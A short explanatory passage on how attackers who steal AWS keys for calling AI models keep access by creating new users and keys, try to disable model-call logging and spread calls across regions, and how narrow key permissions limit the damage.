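Cancelling a stolen key may not lock the attacker out. Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims* describes attackers who used a leaked key to create a new user in the victim's account and, in some cases, more keys for calling models. The victim then has to find and remove all of these. Open sessions can also be hard to end, as Trigger.dev found with its Amazon logins in 2025.

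Attackers may also interfere with detection. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, some check whether the victim is logging model calls and try to turn the logging off. Others spread their calls across regions, so an alert limited to one region misses most of them.

Narrow permissions make it easier to shut out someone who steals a key and to find out what they did. If the key can call one model but can't create users, issue keys or change log settings, the thief loses access once the owner cancels it, and the record of their activity stays intact.
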